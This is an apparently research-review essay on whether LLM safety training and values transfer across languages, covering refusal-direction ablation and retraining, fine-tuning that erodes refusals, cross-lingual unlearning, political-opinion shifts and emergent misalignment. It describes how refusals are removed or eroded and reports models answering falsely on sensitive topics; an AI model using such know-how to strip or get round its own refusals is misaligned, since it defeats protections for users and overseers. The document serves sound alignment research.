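English-only training removed most of the compliance with harmful requests in every language. The researchers still call it "insufficient to ensure cross-lingual safety" because they are judging whether a model is ready for release, and this one answers a fifth of harmful requests in Slovenian. But Slovenian compliance fell from 73.3% to 19.8% without a single Slovenian example, which would be hard to explain if the model's values were stored entirely separately for each language.

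The purest version of the shared view doesn't fit the results either, because the size of the effect varied by language. The log-odds of compliance fell by about 7.3 in Spanish, 5.9 in Polish and 4.0 in Italian, but by only 2.4 in Slovenian and Lithuanian. Refusals returned in every language, but less so in some languages with less text, as the access view predicts.

Training on all twelve languages may have worked better than training on English alone simply because the full set is larger, with 34,668 pairs compared with 2,889. The run on six high-resource languages helps separate the effect of more data from the effect of more languages. It used six times as much data as the English run, still with no Slovenian, and lowered the log-odds of Slovenian compliance by a further 0.7. Going from six languages to twelve only doubled the data but lowered the log-odds by another 2.1. Slovak, Lithuanian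 and Latvian also improved more in this last step. Examples in a language or its close relatives therefore seem to add something that examples in English, German or Spanish don't. They may improve that language's access to a shared store or build refusals specific to it.

This pattern disappears in the 8B model. According to the paper's text, training on all twelve languages gave the lowest compliance in both models, but its table shows that in the 8B model this run did worst of the four. English-only training even appears to have transferred better to other languages in the small model than in the large one.

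I suspect unusable answers explain part of this. After English-only training, the 70B model almost always replied in the language of the request, while the 8B model did so 23% of the time in Slovak and 44% in Slovenian. The researchers also gave each model 50 ordinary writing tasks per language and had an AI judge grade the results from 1 to 5. In the six lower-resource languages, the 8B model's average correctness score fell from 2.1 to 1.1. It may have been writing nonsense, replying in the wrong language or refusing harmless requests. Its scores on a multiple-choice exam held steady, but the exam doesn't test writing. The 70B model's correctness score fell from 4.2 to 3.5 in the same languages and rose slightly in the high-resource ones, so its results on harmful requests are easier to trust.

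### Is English a necessary pivot?

Training on the other eleven languages reduced English compliance from 81.1% to 2.4% in the 70B model and from 74.7% to 2.5% in the 8B model. The models therefore did not need English examples to learn to refuse in English. The experiment varied only the language of the examples, so the models may still rely internally on a concept space closer to English, as Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama-2.

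English may still be an unusually good language to train in. The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs each. These are some of the resulting compliance rates, in percent:

| Training language | Test in English | French | Polish | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 74.7 | 49.7 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
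| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 8.8 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 12.3 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 8.1 |

English training lowered compliance in Latvian more than Latvian training did. In six of the other ten languages, including Italian, Spanish and Polish, English training also worked better than training in the language itself. Some of these answers were probably unusable, but an English refusal to a Latvian request would still show that the model had recognized something wrong with the request.

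Transfer from Latvian to English was much weaker than the reverse, with English compliance still at 35.0% after Latvian training. A more likely explanation than poor data is that the model learns less from text it understands poorly, as Shen and colleagues found with Hausa. A reviewer who checked 100 pairs per language by hand judged only 63 of the rejected Latvian answers dangerous, but the French figure was also 63, and French training transferred very well. If the model did learn less from the Latvian text, the weak transfer is better evidence about how it learns than about where its values are stored.

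### What may have survived the removal

Removing the refusal direction doesn't return a model to its state before safety training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. If that signal also survives the removal of the refusal direction, the Llama models could still detect harmful requests in Slovenian, and training on the English examples only had to reconnect detection to refusal. Transfer would then be much easier than in a model that had to learn both from those examples.

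The removal also seems to have been incomplete in some languages. Before retraining, the ablated 8B model complied with 74.7% of requests in English but only 26.2% in German. The ablated 70B model complied with 49.8% in German. Evasive or harmless replies may account for some of the gap. The rejected answers in RefusEU came from the same ablated 70B model, and in the manual check only 72 of 100 German ones addressed the request.

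The language of the replies may be another trace of earlier refusal training. After training on German refusals alone, the 8B model answered German requests in German only 17% of the time. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* doesn't report which language it used instead. If it was English, the training probably revived refusals the model had already learned, because all the new examples were in German.

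A model with no earlier safety training gives a cleaner test. Shen and colleagues used one and found poor results in low-resource languages. mGPT had no such training either, but English DPO still made its text less toxic in 17 languages, so transfer doesn't always depend on reviving earlier safety training. Nobody has repeated the RefusEU comparison on such a model.

### Method, model size or language distance?

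The distance between two languages explains little about how well safety training transfers between them. In the single-language runs, training in French left compliance at 13.4% in Italian, a close relative, but at 1.4% in Slovenian. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, yet for each of them, training in English worked better than training in the other. The researchers report similar rates for Polish and Czech and for Spanish and Portuguese, but with one run per language it is hard to tell a pattern from noise.

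In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning to small models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Most of these models were also less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly worked less well than other methods, such as changing the prompt, so a shortage of Italian examples can't be the whole problem.

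There is also no good evidence that safety training transfers better across languages in larger models. In RefusEU, the comparison between the two sizes depends on how many of the smaller model's answers were usable. In the toxicity experiments, the larger models improved less, but the researchers trained under 2% of the larger models' parameters and all of the small models' parameters.

The training method is a more likely explanation. RefusEU and the toxicity study used DPO, while the disappointing results in Italian and the low-resource languages came mostly from supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared the two methods in *CROCO*, but on general ability, not safety. For DPO, they had each model write 64 answers to every prompt, scored the answers with a reward model trained on English preferences, and trained on pairs of better and worse answers. For supervised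 fine-tuning, they used translated instruction data. The table shows how EuroLLM-9B's scores changed in three languages absent from the training data.

| Method | Norwegian | Portuguese | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −5.7 | −8.2 | −5.2 |
| DPO on the model's own answers | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO depends only on which answer is better, so it can tolerate faulty translations that supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy. But the supervised runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs, and answers that the model hadn't written itself. When the researchers used other models' answers for DPO, its benefit shrank. Some of DPO's advantage may therefore come from the lower learning rate and from training on the model's own answers.

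Results are mixed on whether DPO improves safety more than supervised fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues compared the two methods on MultiJail in five languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, average compliance with harmful prompts fell from 34.9% to 25.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 17.1% with DPO. In Gemma-2-9B, which started at 12.3%, the two methods ended within half a point of each other. In Hausa, Lemofouet and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on their best data made a model refuse 40.5% of harmless requests, and that adding DPO reduced this to 11.0%.

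Supervised fine-tuning can also work well when the data are broad enough. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on safety data in many languages and tested them in up to 60. Supervised fine-tuning alone cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 15.9% to 1.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 14.1%. After DPO, it complied with 2.0% of harmful requests and refused 5.3% of harmless ones, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain its low compliance. That tendency remains a concern for Olmo-3-7B, which refused 19.8% of harmless requests after both stages, up from 2.7%.

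In the same experiments, languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. Miao and colleagues tested this more directly by leaving one language at a time out of Gemma-2-9B's safety training. On MultiJail, average compliance in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because another table in the study gives Bengali a starting rate of 20.3%. Both studies trained on several languages at once, so they show that safety training can reach a new language, but not that training in English alone is enough.

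How well a model knows a language before safety training seems to explain these results better than size or distance. It fits the findings that training in Hausa failed even in Hausa, that training in Latvian transferred weakly to other languages, and that toxicity is linked to translation matching. Results from two reward models also fit. Shen and colleagues' reward model, built on Llama-2, performed at about chance in low-resource languages, even though its training data included them. The reward model in *CROCO*, built on the much more multilingual Qwen3-8B and trained only on English preferences, chose the better answer 88.2% of the time across 23 languages. The comparison is rough because the tests and languages differ.

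The inconsistent results in Italian don't fit this explanation, because these model families were trained on a lot of Italian. The safety training method may matter more in Italian. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same English examples, one with each method, then test both copies in Italian and Slovenian on harmful and harmless requests.

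## Is lost safe behavior erased or only out of reach?

The Llama models retrained on RefusEU may have regained their refusals so easily because much of their earlier safety training had survived. Safety training could also survive in models that lose refusals through fine-tuning. When harmless training in Portuguese makes a model answer more harmful Portuguese requests, it may have erased what the model learned in safety training or only stopped the model from using it. If what the model learned is intact, uneven losses are evidence about how each language connects to it, not about whether it is stored in one place or several.

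Erasure means that fine-tuning has removed a behavior from the weights, so the model would have to learn it again. Disconnection means that what produced the behavior is still in the weights but no longer affects the answers. To tell them apart, researchers can retrain the model and see how little training it needs. For language $L$, the saving is

$$S_L = 1 - \frac{n_L^{\text{again}}}{n_L^{\text{first}}}$$

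Here $n_L^{\text{again}}$ is the number of refusal examples the eroded model needs to reach a given refusal rate, and $n_L^{\text{first}}$ is the number needed by a copy that never had safety training. If the copy needs 1,000 examples and the eroded model needs 10, the saving is $1 - 10/1{,}000 = 0.99$, which suggests the safe behavior was disconnected. A saving near zero suggests it was erased.

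The language of the examples matters too. Suppose a model has lost its refusals in both English and Portuguese. If a few English examples restore refusals in both languages, both probably lost their connection to a shared store. If Portuguese refusals return only after a few Portuguese examples, Portuguese lost its own connection, which could have been to a shared store or a separate one. If English refusals return after a few examples but Portuguese refusals take as many as they do in the copy without safety training, fine-tuning erased something that only Portuguese used.

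### Refusals that returned after ten examples

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a simple version of this test without comparing languages. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially gave safe answers to all of their harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a very small dataset reduced the share of safe answers to 0%. They then trained the model on ten harmful requests, each paired with a refusal that the original model had written, and the share rose to about 99%.

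Zheng and colleagues call such losses "spurious forgetting" and split performance into two parts:

$$\text{Task performance} = \text{Task alignment} + \text{Underlying knowledge}$$

Task alignment here means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of task, not safety. The plus sign can't be literal, because a model that has all the knowledge but can't apply it scores close to zero. Multiplying task alignment by knowledge would describe the reported results better.

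The main evidence for the split comes from an experiment with invented biographies. Researchers trained a new model on statements about 100,000 fictional people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% when they retrained the model after step 150, and 96% when they retrained it at the end of the stage. The retraining contained none of the tested facts, so those facts must have survived in the model.

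The safety experiment did not include anything like those untested facts. Refusals are much alike, so ten examples might teach a model to refuse even if it had lost its earlier safe behavior entirely. The 99% figure also covers only harmful requests, so the model may have begun refusing everything. A rough comparison favors disconnection over erasure. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a Llama-2-7B with no earlier safety training still answered more than half of harmful requests after fine-tuning on safety data, even in high-resource languages. But the two studies used different data and tests, and nobody gave the same ten examples to a model without safety training.

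The result also doesn't show which part of the behavior survived. If the internal signal of harmfulness stayed intact, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ten examples may have been enough to rebuild its link to refusal. But safety training had created that link too, so fine-tuning could have erased it even if the model still recognized harm.

Researchers disagree about which layers are disrupted when fine-tuning makes a model lose safe behavior. Zheng and colleagues point to the earliest layers. When they kept the bottom six layers fixed during the damaging fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.15% of requests instead of 99.8%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning leaves the internal representation of safety in place but disrupts late feed-forward layers, which determine whether that representation leads to a refusal. Both could be right,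 since changes in early layers carry through to late ones. Poppi and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights also shows that protecting one location doesn't always protect refusals.

### Signs that safety structure survives

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, looked for structure that survived fine-tuning, without retraining the fine-tuned models. They measured the loss of six models, or how poorly each predicts a given text, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The losses before and after had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 across 330 harmful instructions, and about zero to 0.55 across ordinary instructions.

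They also changed the weights of Llama-3-8B slightly in two directions and mapped how the loss rose and fell. By their measure, fine-tuning changed the shape of this map by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general content. They conclude that safety behaviors are "not erased but shifted" to less influential parts of the model.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. A correlation doesn't change when every text shifts by the same amount. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text equally, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become more likely to produce all of them. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions should also change predictions most for text similar to those instructions, whether or not safety has a protected place in the model. A better comparison would use harmless text that is as unlike the fine-tuning data as the harmful instructions are.

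Bach and colleagues then restored safe behavior by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on harmful examples while limiting the effect on ordinary ones. Afterward, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.0% of test requests, Qwen2.5-7B to 1.5% and Llama-2-7B to none. The method is a useful repair, but its success doesn't show that the old safety behavior was still there, because it trains directly against harmful content and might also work on a model that had never learned to refuse.

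### How harmless training can disturb refusals

Harmless training examples needn't have anything to do with safety, so it isn't obvious why they should damage it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that the model starts at the best possible point for safe behavior. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safe behavior is approximately

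$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's safe answers respond to movement in each direction. In most directions the response is tiny, but in a few it is large, and safety depends mainly on those.

A model has billions of weights, so training on an unrelated task usually starts by moving them in a direction almost perpendicular to the few directions that safe behavior is sensitive to. Training would do little harm if it continued in a straight line, but its direction changes as the weights change, and it can turn toward the sensitive directions.

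An invented model with two weights shows how. The new task uses $w$, refusals depend on $s$, and both start at zero. The task's loss is $-w - cws$, where $c$ is the strength of the coupling between the weights. At first, changing $s$ does nothing for the task, so training moves only $w$. Once $w$ has grown, increasing $s$ helps the task as well, and training starts to move it. After a short time $t$, $w$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $ct^2/2$. If $\lambda$ is the sensitivity of refusals to $s$, then

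$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time moves $s$ four times as far and does 16 times the damage. Springer and colleagues prove a similar fourth-power law for early training in general. Such growth would explain why refusals can seem stable and then fail quickly.

The researchers call this decline inevitable only under conditions that include a large enough coupling. If $c$ is zero in the example, refusals never decline. The researchers didn't measure the coupling in real models because that would take too much computation, so they measured how far the final weight changes lay along the sensitive directions. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, more overlap generally went with more harmful answers, except on one dataset. When fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA, there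 was no clear relation.

The damage also varied greatly between models. Full fine-tuning on math problems raised the average harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised Llama-3.2-3B's average only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the Llama model ended at 1.10, slightly below its starting score, which contradicts the paper's claim that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

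The theory measures damage by changes in the model's answers, so it applies equally whether safe behavior was erased or disconnected. It makes rapid recovery less surprising, since a short move in a sensitive direction could do great damage and a short move back could repair it. It also suggests how one change in shared weights could affect languages unevenly. Each language could have its own matrix $F_L$, and the same change would do more damage in a language whose refusals are more sensitive to it. Springer and colleagues didn't compare languages.

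### Forgetting facts in one language

The closest controlled experiments on forgetting across languages involve unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model. Researchers teach a model new facts, so they know what it has learned, then train it to forget some of those facts in one language and question it in other languages. Many use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors.

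Four studies did this in different ways. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) taught a model the TOFU facts in ten languages at once. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) taught them in one language at a time. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared seven unlearning methods and tested Hindi and Chinese in both their own scripts and Latin letters. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used facts about recent real events, also in ten languages.

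| Study | Models | Languages | Share of taught facts to forget | Forgetting in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | Aya-Expanse-8B | 10 | 1% | Mostly limited, with large exceptions |
| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 1% | From none to more than half |
| Lizzo and Heck | Llama 3, Mixtral, Aya-23 and others | 5 | 10% | Passed the test with only one method |
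| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 50% | Large with all six methods |

The results may differ partly because the studies removed different amounts. Farashah and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both taught the facts in all ten languages, but one study removed facts about two authors and the other removed half of all the facts taught. Larger changes to the weights are more likely to affect other languages.

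Shao and colleagues also trained a reference model without the facts to be forgotten. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched the correct answer. The model trained on the facts scored 0.77 and the reference model 0.21. After unlearning in one language, the average score in the other nine was between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the method. On average, the models therefore did worse than one never trained on the facts, although the paper describes forgetting across languages as incomplete. Scores also fell on related facts that the models were supposed to keep, from 0.76 to 0.43 in the other languages with the gentlest method. Much of the spread across languages was therefore broader damage. No method could limit forgetting to one language when that was the aim.

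The results differ widely by direction, which the averages don't show. With one method, unlearning in English brought the score in Bengali down to 0.009, but unlearning in Bengali left the score in English at 0.519. Farashah and colleagues found that English was the weaker source in one case. The model kept 38% of its original probability for the correct answers in Russian after unlearning in English, but only 20% in English after unlearning in Russian. Both losses are large, even though the study's general conclusion is that the effects stay mostly within one language.

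Similarity between languages explains some of the pattern. In Farashah and colleagues' data, forgetting spread more between languages with similar grammar, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40. Xiang and colleagues emphasize script and language family. When they taught Qwen the facts in one language and unlearned them in English, the score in the first language fell by 55 points for Turkish, 41 for German, 10 for Russian and not at all for Chinese. Turkish lost more than German even though it is unrelated to English, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

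Lizzo and Heck's results show that script matters even within a language. They counted a fact as forgotten if a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never learned it. After Llama 3 unlearned facts in English with UNLEARN, their earlier method, the facts counted as forgotten in Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but not in Hindi written in its own script. The other six methods failed the test even when unlearning and testing were both in English, so their failure in other languages is poor evidence that the facts were stored separately.

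### Forgotten facts that were still there

Xiang and colleagues found good evidence that facts can remain in a model that doesn't produce them. Before any unlearning, the Qwen model taught in English scored 11 out of 100 when it was questioned in German and had to answer in German. When the researchers asked in German but told it to answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. The model could retrieve the fact from a German question but couldn't express it in German.

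The researchers also partly reversed unlearning without retraining. They made a second model unlearn facts about other authors and computed the direction in which this moved the activations for English questions. Subtracting this direction from the original unlearned model's activations restored about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also restored some of the facts in the other four languages, while random directions had much smaller effects. The direction was computed from different authors, so it couldn't have supplied the missing answers. These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose how much to subtract using the same facts they were trying to recover.

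The unlearned and original models had similar relations between languages in the early and middle layers and differed mainly in the late ones. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it, and that the suppression is largely shared across languages.

For each language, Lizzo and Heck identified the directions in the weights that encoded the facts, then separated the part shared by all languages from the part specific to each. When they removed the shared part, the model forgot the facts in every language but kept its general abilities. Removing the part specific to one language caused forgetting almost only in that language, with a modest loss of general ability.

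Nobody has done this kind of selective ablation for refusals. After losing the part specific to one language, the model could still give the facts in the others, so the common store had survived. The language-specific part may have been a route to the facts, as the access view predicts, or it may have held a piece of them that only that language used. Each language's dependence on something of its own therefore supports the language-bound view less clearly than it first seems to. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Lizzo and Heck use the same experiments to argue that a model can appear to forget in one language while the information remains available through another.

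### Are refusals like facts?

The models learned both the taught facts and refusals after pretraining, which matters because Xiang and colleagues note that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently to unlearning. But each fact has its own answer, while a refusal is nearly the same response to thousands of different requests, so refusals are easier to restore with a few examples and also easier to imitate. Lizzo and Heck warn that models may store conversational norms differently from facts.

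Farashah and colleagues provide some evidence that a general tendency spreads across languages more easily than the removal of a fact does. After they trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" instead of stereotyped answers about nationalities, it gave stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages. However, the model may have learned a general habit of choosing "Unknown" while keeping the stereotypes. Without an extra penalty during training, it tended to give neutral answers even to unrelated questions.

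Unlearning methods also often train a model to withhold an answer. In their main experiments, Xiang and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer "I don't know" over the correct answer. This is closer to safety training than to the erosion of safe behavior, in which a model stops withholding answers. They found similar patterns with two methods that don't teach a particular reply, so the result doesn't depend on that phrase. If fine-tuning suppresses refusals in a similar way, the model could still have its original tendency to refuse, overridden by a new tendency to answer.

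None of the studies reviewed here eroded a model's refusals through fine-tuning, then retrained it in one language and measured recovery in the others. The retraining on RefusEU came after researchers had deliberately removed the refusal direction, and Zheng and colleagues didn't compare languages. Such an experiment could start with one of Hawkins and colleagues' models that lost refusals in both English and Portuguese. Researchers would add English refusals a few at a time and test both languages at each step on harmful and harmless requests. They would also need to give the same examples to a copy without safety training to tell whether the model was recovering its old refusals or learning new ones.

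## Do refusals stand for values?

Nearly all the studies of uneven loss measure refusals, partly because they are easy to count. But a model could lose many refusals while its other dispositions stay the same, or keep refusing while its opinions change. Research on political opinions, cultural attitudes, broad misbehavior and flattery gives some evidence of whether those dispositions vary across languages in the same way refusals do.

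### What would count as a value

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" behind its subjective judgments in many contexts. A model's answers can vary even if this structure is stable. When the researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, individual answers varied but clustered around a center. On this definition, a single answer is weak evidence of a value.

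Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, treat consistency as necessary for having a value. A model that supports euthanasia should still support it when researchers reword the question, ask a related one, request an essay instead of a multiple-choice answer, or translate the question. Using about 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, they found that large models were fairly consistent across all four changes, though less so on controversial topics.

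Refusal is weak evidence of a value in this sense. Refusals are much alike whatever the request, and because models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, a model can stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, argue that tests of refusal "only check rule compliance". Their test has about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In each pair, the prompts take opposite sides. For example, one asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are beneficial. A model with a stable view should support one side and resist the other.

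Each pair scores from 0 (the answers contradict each other) to 100 (they express the same view). Refusing both prompts counts as 100 and refusing one as 50, so refusals add the refusal rate to the average score. Subtracting that rate shows how consistent a model is when it answers both prompts.

| Model | Overall score | Refusal rate (%) | Score when it answers both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 69 | 30 | 71 |
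| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 7 | 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 7 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 0.1 | 25 |

Sonnet 4 and Scout refused about equally often, but Sonnet 4 was three times as consistent when it answered. Haiku 3.5 refused over four times as often as Sonnet 4 but was about as consistent. Declining to argue for a position differs from declining to help with a crime, and the test counts neutral answers as consistent. Still, these models' refusal rates are a poor measure of how stable their views are.

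Refusals aren't completely separate from other dispositions, though. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing in specific domains, such as cybersecurity, and found that this could cause misaligned behavior in other domains. A loss of refusals can therefore come with a wider change, even if it is a poor measure of that change.

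### Political opinions in five languages

The best evidence on a disposition other than refusal comes from Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They asked 15 models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. Six models gave reasonably stable answers when the wording changed. Across these six, no language differed significantly from English in overall left-right stance, though there were a few differences on single issues, such as more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian.

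Agreement between languages doesn't show that a model uses the same stored opinion in both. Suppose a model scores −0.4 in both English and Italian, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It may have one opinion that it expresses in both languages, or a separate opinion for each that match because the English and Italian training texts were similar. Suppose training in English alone then moves the English score to 0.2. The Italian score should also move to about 0.2 if the model has one opinion, but stay near −0.4 if it has two.

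Weeber and colleagues ran this test on Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos written in English and presented each with the answer options in both orders, which gave 20,000 examples. To move a model to the right, they trained it with DPO to prefer agreeing with right-wing statements and disagreeing with left-wing ones, and they reversed these preferences to move it to the left.

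The models' opinions shifted in all five languages, mostly by similar amounts. Two models, two directions of training and eight policy issues give 32 comparisons between the languages. The paper reports only one significant difference, on the welfare state in the version of Llama trained toward the right. Chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% level. The shifts to the right were larger than those to the left because the models leaned left to begin with.

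The design avoids a weakness of refusal training, which can make a model more inclined to refuse anything. The preferred answer was "agree" in half the examples and "disagree" in the other half, so a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing can't explain the shift. The models had to respond to what a statement meant, in languages that the training data didn't include. The opinions were so similar before training that there is little reason to assume five separate sets, though it remains possible that there were five and English training shifted them all in the same way.

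"Almost equally" is less certain than it sounds. Some issues had few statements (16 on migration, for example), and the significance test treated the five languages as independent samples even though all five used the same statements. Both make small differences hard to detect. The share of clear answers also fell from 98% to 87% in French and Spanish, but only from 99% to 96% in English. (The first figures average six models and the second only the four trained versions.)

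The new opinions also carried over only partly to another kind of task. When Weeber and colleagues had the models write short opinionated statements, even the versions trained to lean right still mostly leaned left, though less than before. Judged by consistency across uses, the training changed the models' survey answers more than it changed a general political outlook.

All five languages have plenty of training text, so the shared view and the access view predict the same result. Weeber and colleagues expect languages with less text to behave like English too, but the low refusal rates in Swahili and Amharic are a reason to doubt that.

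### Cultural values in an older model

The results of an earlier study leaned toward separate storage. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned mT5, a model that fills gaps in text, on passages from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They tested it in 13 languages with 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. For example, they checked whether the model gave "important" or "unimportant" the higher probability in "It is ___ to do interesting work."

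Training on 2,000 sentences flipped between 7% and 43% of the answers, depending on the text and the languages. Answers in Farsi changed far more than the others, whatever the training language. Choenni and colleagues speculate that the model encodes cultural information separately for each language, since they would expect a joint encoding to change more uniformly.

That inference has the same problem as inferring separate stores of values from unequal losses of refusals. An answer flips when the model's preference crosses 50%, so a language with many near-even preferences will have the most flipped answers even if training shifts every preference by the same amount. Choenni and colleagues themselves suggest that the model's confidence varies between languages.

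Other results in the study fit shared storage better. Training in Korean or Russian changed answers in German, and only 14% of the shifts in a test language were specific to one training language. After training in a single language, answers in different test languages also became very similar.

It is also unclear whether the model was learning values at all. When training in two languages flipped the same answer, fewer than 5% of the most influential examples were translations of each other, so the meaning of the text probably wasn't the main cause. Most of the analysis concerns a 0.3-billion-parameter version of mT5 that wasn't trained as an assistant. The study is therefore more useful as history than as evidence of how current assistants store their alignment.

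### Misalignment learned in English

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow harmful training, comes closer to a change in values than a loss of refusals does. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. If a model trained on harmful examples in English learns the broad solution, it should misbehave in other languages too.

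*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests this on Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on insecure text in English and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The models seemed to have a shared direction for misalignment, and transfer was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with it.

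A shared disposition that the models access better in some languages than in others would predict both this spread and its unevenness, whereas a completely separate set of values for each language would not predict the spread. However, eight languages are too few to separate the effect of overlap with the direction from the effects of other things that vary with it, such as how well the models know each language. Fluency is a particular concern because Cohere Labs got many confused answers from Tiny Aya even before fine-tuning.

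Other models may also behave differently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that emergent misalignment was far from universal across 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports signs that larger models are more susceptible, so the effect may be stronger in models larger than Tiny Aya.

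Even equal rates of misalignment in two languages wouldn't prove that the model had acquired the same disposition in both. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and shows that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. For instance, a model might give dangerous advice in Hindi and express hostility in English, yet have the same misalignment rate in both.

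### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied the character that a model adopts by default, which is broader than any single behavior. They recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B while it answered questions normally and while it played other roles, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They repeated this in 31 languages and compared each direction with the English one.

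On average, the cosine similarity to English fell from 0.846 in high-resource languages to 0.777 in medium-resource and 0.577 in low-resource ones. Spanish was highest at 0.911 and Swahili lowest at 0.378. Measurement noise explains little of this drop. Two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so if the true English and Swahili directions were identical, their measured similarity should be about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93$.

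Part of the difference may reflect how well the model plays roles in each language. It fully adopted the role in 82% of its answers in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. The pattern persisted when Yoo and colleagues used all the answers, but using them all doesn't remove the difference in skill. They conclude that the languages share part of their representation of the assistant.

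Chinese is the most interesting exception. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the model has presumably seen a lot of Chinese text, yet the similarity to English was only 0.621. The default and role-playing states were also further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Poor access can't easily explain these results. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona includes extra rule-following, since Qwen3 models decline to answer or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. If so, this part of alignment would be tied to one language, consistent with the language-bound view. The explanation is speculative, but if it is right, Chinese shouldn't stand out in the same way in models from developers outside China.

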